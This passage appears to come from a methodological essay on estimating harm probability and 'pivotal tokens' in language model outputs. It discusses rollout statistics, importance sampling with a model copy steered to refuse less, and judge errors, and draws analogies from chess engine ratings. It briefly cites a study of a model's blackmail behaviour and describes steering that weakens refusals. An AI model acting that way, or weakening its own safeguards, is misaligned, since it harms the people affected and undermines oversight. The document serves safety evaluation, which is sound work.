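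The remedy is to also analyse safe traces from the same prompts, since they contain large upward swings in harm probability too. If the harm probability jumps to 0.5 at some token, by definition half of the continuations from there end safely, so on average there is one safe trace with such a jump for every harmful one. If the word "However" comes just before the largest rise in 30% of harmful traces, we need to know how often it appears in safe traces and what happens after it. Ko and colleagues and Merrill and Srivastava included traces with both outcomes, but the blackmail experiment by Macar and colleagues did not.

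Picking the option with the best results is just as risky in chess. Flick and colleagues used 6,960 games between engines to pick the best of four replies for Black in each of six situations. In new games, those replies scored 3 to 4 percentage points lower than Stockfish's own choices, although the difference could be due to chance.

### Rollouts that don't match the trace

Swings cancel on average only if the next token in the trace comes from the same distribution as the rollouts, which is not the case for a greedy base trace. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and leads to success 90% of the time, while the only alternative leads to success 40% of the time. The success probability before this token is 0.7. In a sampled trace, it then rises to 0.9 or falls to 0.4, and these changes average zero. In a greedy trace, it always rises to 0.9, so the average swing is +0.2.

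Both studies by Bigelow and colleagues combine greedy base traces with rollouts at temperature 1. Their graphs can show where a particular trace forks, but one can't compare the sum of the squared swings with $H_0(1-H_0)$, because that identity describes sampled traces.

Changing the temperature causes a similar drift. In the same example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the first choice's probability from 0.6 to 0.69, and the success probability before the choice from 0.70 to 0.75. If researchers recorded the trace at temperature 1 but sampled the rollouts at 0.5, the success probability would seem to fall by an average of about 5 percentage points at each such choice.

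Ko and colleagues used the same temperature and token cut-offs for traces and rollouts, but not the same length limits. On AIME problems, traces could run to 8,192 tokens but rollouts only to 4,096. If a solution needs 5,000 tokens, every rollout from the beginning hits the limit before finishing, while one that starts 2,000 tokens in can finish. The estimated success probability would then rise along the trace even if the true one didn't. A similar limit may also explain one of the forks in *Forking Fast*, where the reasoning model's continuations stop giving an answer.

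A simple way to check for all of these mismatches is to average all the swings in traces sampled without regard to how they end. If the average is clearly different from zero, the traces and the rollouts came from different distributions.

### Harm too rare for rollouts to find

If the probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, 100 rollouts will miss it 99% of the time. Seeing no harm in 100 rollouts is compatible with any probability up to about 3%, so a pivotal token can go undetected. A token that raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 makes harm a hundred times as likely, yet there is still a 37% chance that 100 rollouts after it contain nothing harmful. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful output.

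Greedy decoding reveals even less. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that four models gave no harmful replies under greedy decoding, yet assigned average probabilities ranging from 0.004 to 0.211 to harmful continuations.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They take replies from an altered copy of the model that is much more likely to answer harmfully, then correct for the alteration:

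$$\hat{H}_0 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the sampled replies, $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to each one, and $h$ is 1 if the judge calls the reply harmful. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 runs, and the altered model writes it once in ten. Each time the reply turns up, it counts as 0.001 instead of 1. The estimate then averages $0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$, which is the original model's rate.

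The altered copy must produce harmful outputs often enough to provide examples, but stay close enough to the original that the weights don't vary wildly. Angell and colleagues made the copy less likely to refuse by adding a pattern to its hidden states. They could soften the change by mixing the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or by switching to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They tested settings on a tenth of the queries and chose the ones that gave the steadiest estimates.

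The method matched the results from 10,000 ordinary replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it needed only 500 samples to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. However, the comparison is crude for the rarest harms. At that probability, 10,000 ordinary replies contain one harmful reply on average and often none, and Angell and colleagues left out the queries with none. The smallest estimate among their examples, 5 in a trillion, is far too small for ordinary sampling to confirm. The method can also underestimate the probability, without any sign of the error, if the altered copy rarely writes some type of harmful reply that the original would.

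The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of harm from about 1 in 8 million to 0.28. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the effect of wording, but not by a factor of two million. A token may therefore be pivotal under one wording of a prompt but barely affect the probability of harm under another.

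Researchers could apply importance sampling on both sides of a token in the middle of a reply, although Angell and colleagues use it only for whole prompts. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. Angell and colleagues also haven't tried it on models that write thinking traces.

### Judges that make the same mistake every time

A judge's errors do little harm if they are equally common in all texts. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe outputs and misses a share $m$ of harmful ones. The measured harm probability is then

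$$f + (1-f-m)\,H$$

With $f = 0.02$ and $m = 0.10$, a true swing of 0.50 appears as 0.44, and a flat curve stays flat.

Judge errors that depend on the wording are a much more serious problem, because once a misleading word is in the prefix, it is in every output the judge reads. If a model would name a poison in a tenth of its replies, and the judge wrongly flags 40% of the harmless replies that name it, the measured harm probability jumps from 0.04 to 0.40 at the poison's name, even though none of the replies is harmful. Fresh rollouts would show the same jump, because the judge would repeat its mistake. To catch the error, people or a second judge with different weaknesses would have to label a sample of continuations from before and after the token.

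A cut-off can also turn a small change in score into a large change in harm probability. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. If a token raises the score of every continuation from 0.50 to 0.75, the harm probability rises from 0 to 1. If it raises every score from 0.25 to 0.50, the harm probability stays at 0.

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used a chess engine to rank fourteen world champions. For over 37,000 positions from championship matches, they compared the engine's score for the move played with its score for the best move, then averaged the differences. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first. Chess players argued at length about the method because the engine, Crafty, was fallible. It searched only 12 half-moves ahead and was weaker than many of the champions it was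 used to rank. Guid and Bratko argued that small errors would cancel out over so many positions.

Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, replied that the ranking only showed who played most like Crafty. By this measure, the same limited version of Crafty would come first, ahead of much stronger engines. Riis also gave examples of great moves that Crafty had misjudged. One was a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov, which Crafty marked down by more than two pawns and didn't rank among its 20 best moves.

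In an answer published with Riis's criticism, Guid and Bratko showed that a weak judge can still put players in the right order. Let $p$ be the chance that a player finds the best move, $p_c$ the chance that the computer does, and $n$ the number of inferior moves. If everyone's mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the inferior moves, the computer will agree with the player's move with probability

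$$p' = p\,p_c + \frac{(1-p)(1-p_c)}{n}$$

With $p_c = 0.7$ and $n = 10$, players who find the best move 90, 80 and 70% of the time score 63.3, 56.6 and 49.9%. These scores are too low, but they rank the players correctly.

The key assumption is that the errors are independent. Riis's examples suggest that Crafty failed most often in the deep attacking positions that Kasparov favoured and Capablanca avoided. Suppose that the engine is right in 70% of the first player's positions and 50% of the second's, and that the first player finds the best move 80% of the time and the second 90%. The formula then gives the first player 56.6% and the second 45.5%, which ranks the weaker player higher. A language model judge that misreads certain words distorts swings in the same way.

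The ranking held up fairly well in Guid and Bratko's follow-up, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, which repeated the analysis with stronger engines and various search depths. Capablanca remained first and Wilhelm Steinitz last. But Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, while the engine Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov higher, and Bobby Fischer did much better under Rybka. Only the large differences therefore held across engines. Even those need careful interpretation, because Capablanca tended to play simpler positions. When Guid and Bratko adjusted for complexity in their first study, Vladimir Kramnik came out ahead of him.

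Chess engines can disagree considerably about the same position. At the same search depth, ten engine versions scored a position from a 1914 game anywhere from +0.20 to −0.35 pawns. That 0.55-pawn range is more than four times the players' average loss per move in the 2006 championship match. Part of the disagreement cancels when one engine scores both the move played and the best move. Anderson and colleagues avoided the problem entirely by using tablebases. Language model researchers do something similar when they choose problems whose answers a program can check.

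Adding rollouts brings an estimate closer to a fixed quantity, but searching further ahead changes the score itself. Guid and Bratko therefore recommend searching every position to the same depth. A time limit doesn't ensure this, because a faster processor can search more positions in the same time. When Flick and colleagues repeated their experiment with a rewritten program on a faster computer, draws at the weakest setting rose from 1.1% to 18.8% of games. They couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the hardware, and in later experiments they fixed the number of positions the engine could search.

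### The choice of scale

Which of two tokens is more pivotal may depend on the scale used to measure the change in harm probability. The table compares three such changes. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm.

| Harm probability | Difference | Change in log-odds | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 0.071 |
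| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0099 | 4.62 | 0.036 |

Which change is largest depends on the scale. The plain difference is the right scale for measuring how much of an outcome was decided at a token, because only on that scale do upward and downward changes cancel on average and their squares add up, on average, to $H_0(1-H_0)$. Log-odds are better for rare harm, since a hundredfold increase in a tiny risk is still a small difference.

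However, log-odds magnify noise when counts are low, so a single harmful rollout could be enough to make a token look pivotal. Log-odds are minus infinity when no rollouts are harmful, so analysts commonly add half a rollout to both the harmful and harmless counts. Going from 0 harmful rollouts in 100 to 1 in 100 then raises the log-odds by 1.1, nearly three times as much as a real rise in the probability of harm from 0.50 to 0.60.

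Chess analysts face the same choice in games that are already decided, where a raw loss in centipawns looks worse than it is. Riis calls a move that only delays a certain win a "harmless" mistake. Guid and Bratko found that engines' scores for won positions tend to keep growing with search depth, which makes the distortion worse. The Lichess formula corrects for this with a logistic curve, and *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports that players' average results fit such a curve almost perfectly. The curve's steepness depends on the engine, partly because some engines value a queen at nine pawns and others at ten. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) recommends scaling each loss to the advantage one side already has, instead of averaging raw centipawns.

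A token can also look pivotal because of how the outcome is defined. As Flick and colleagues raised the engine's strength in their first experiment, White's share of wins fell from 51.0% to 42.4%. Most of the lost wins became draws, so White's score, counting a draw as half a win, fell only from about 53.4% to 51.8%. In text, vague but harmless answers are a similar middle category. A token that turns refusals into such answers would look pivotal in a study of refusal but not in a study of harm.

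### Checking a claimed pivotal token

- Did the change appear again in fresh rollouts, taken after the researchers had picked out the token?
- How many positions did they test, and how many false alarms would chance produce among them?
- How likely was the model to write that token? If its probability was $p$, it can't have moved the outcome by more than $1-p$, however large the effect of forcing in another one.
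- Did they also analyse traces from the same prompts that ended the other way?
- Did the trace and the rollouts have the same temperature, token cut-offs and length limit?
- If no rollout was harmful, were there enough of them? Zero out of $N$ is compatible with a probability of up to about $3/N$.
- Has a person or a second judge checked the labels on both sides of the token?
- Does the scale fit the question, and would the token still stand out on another one?
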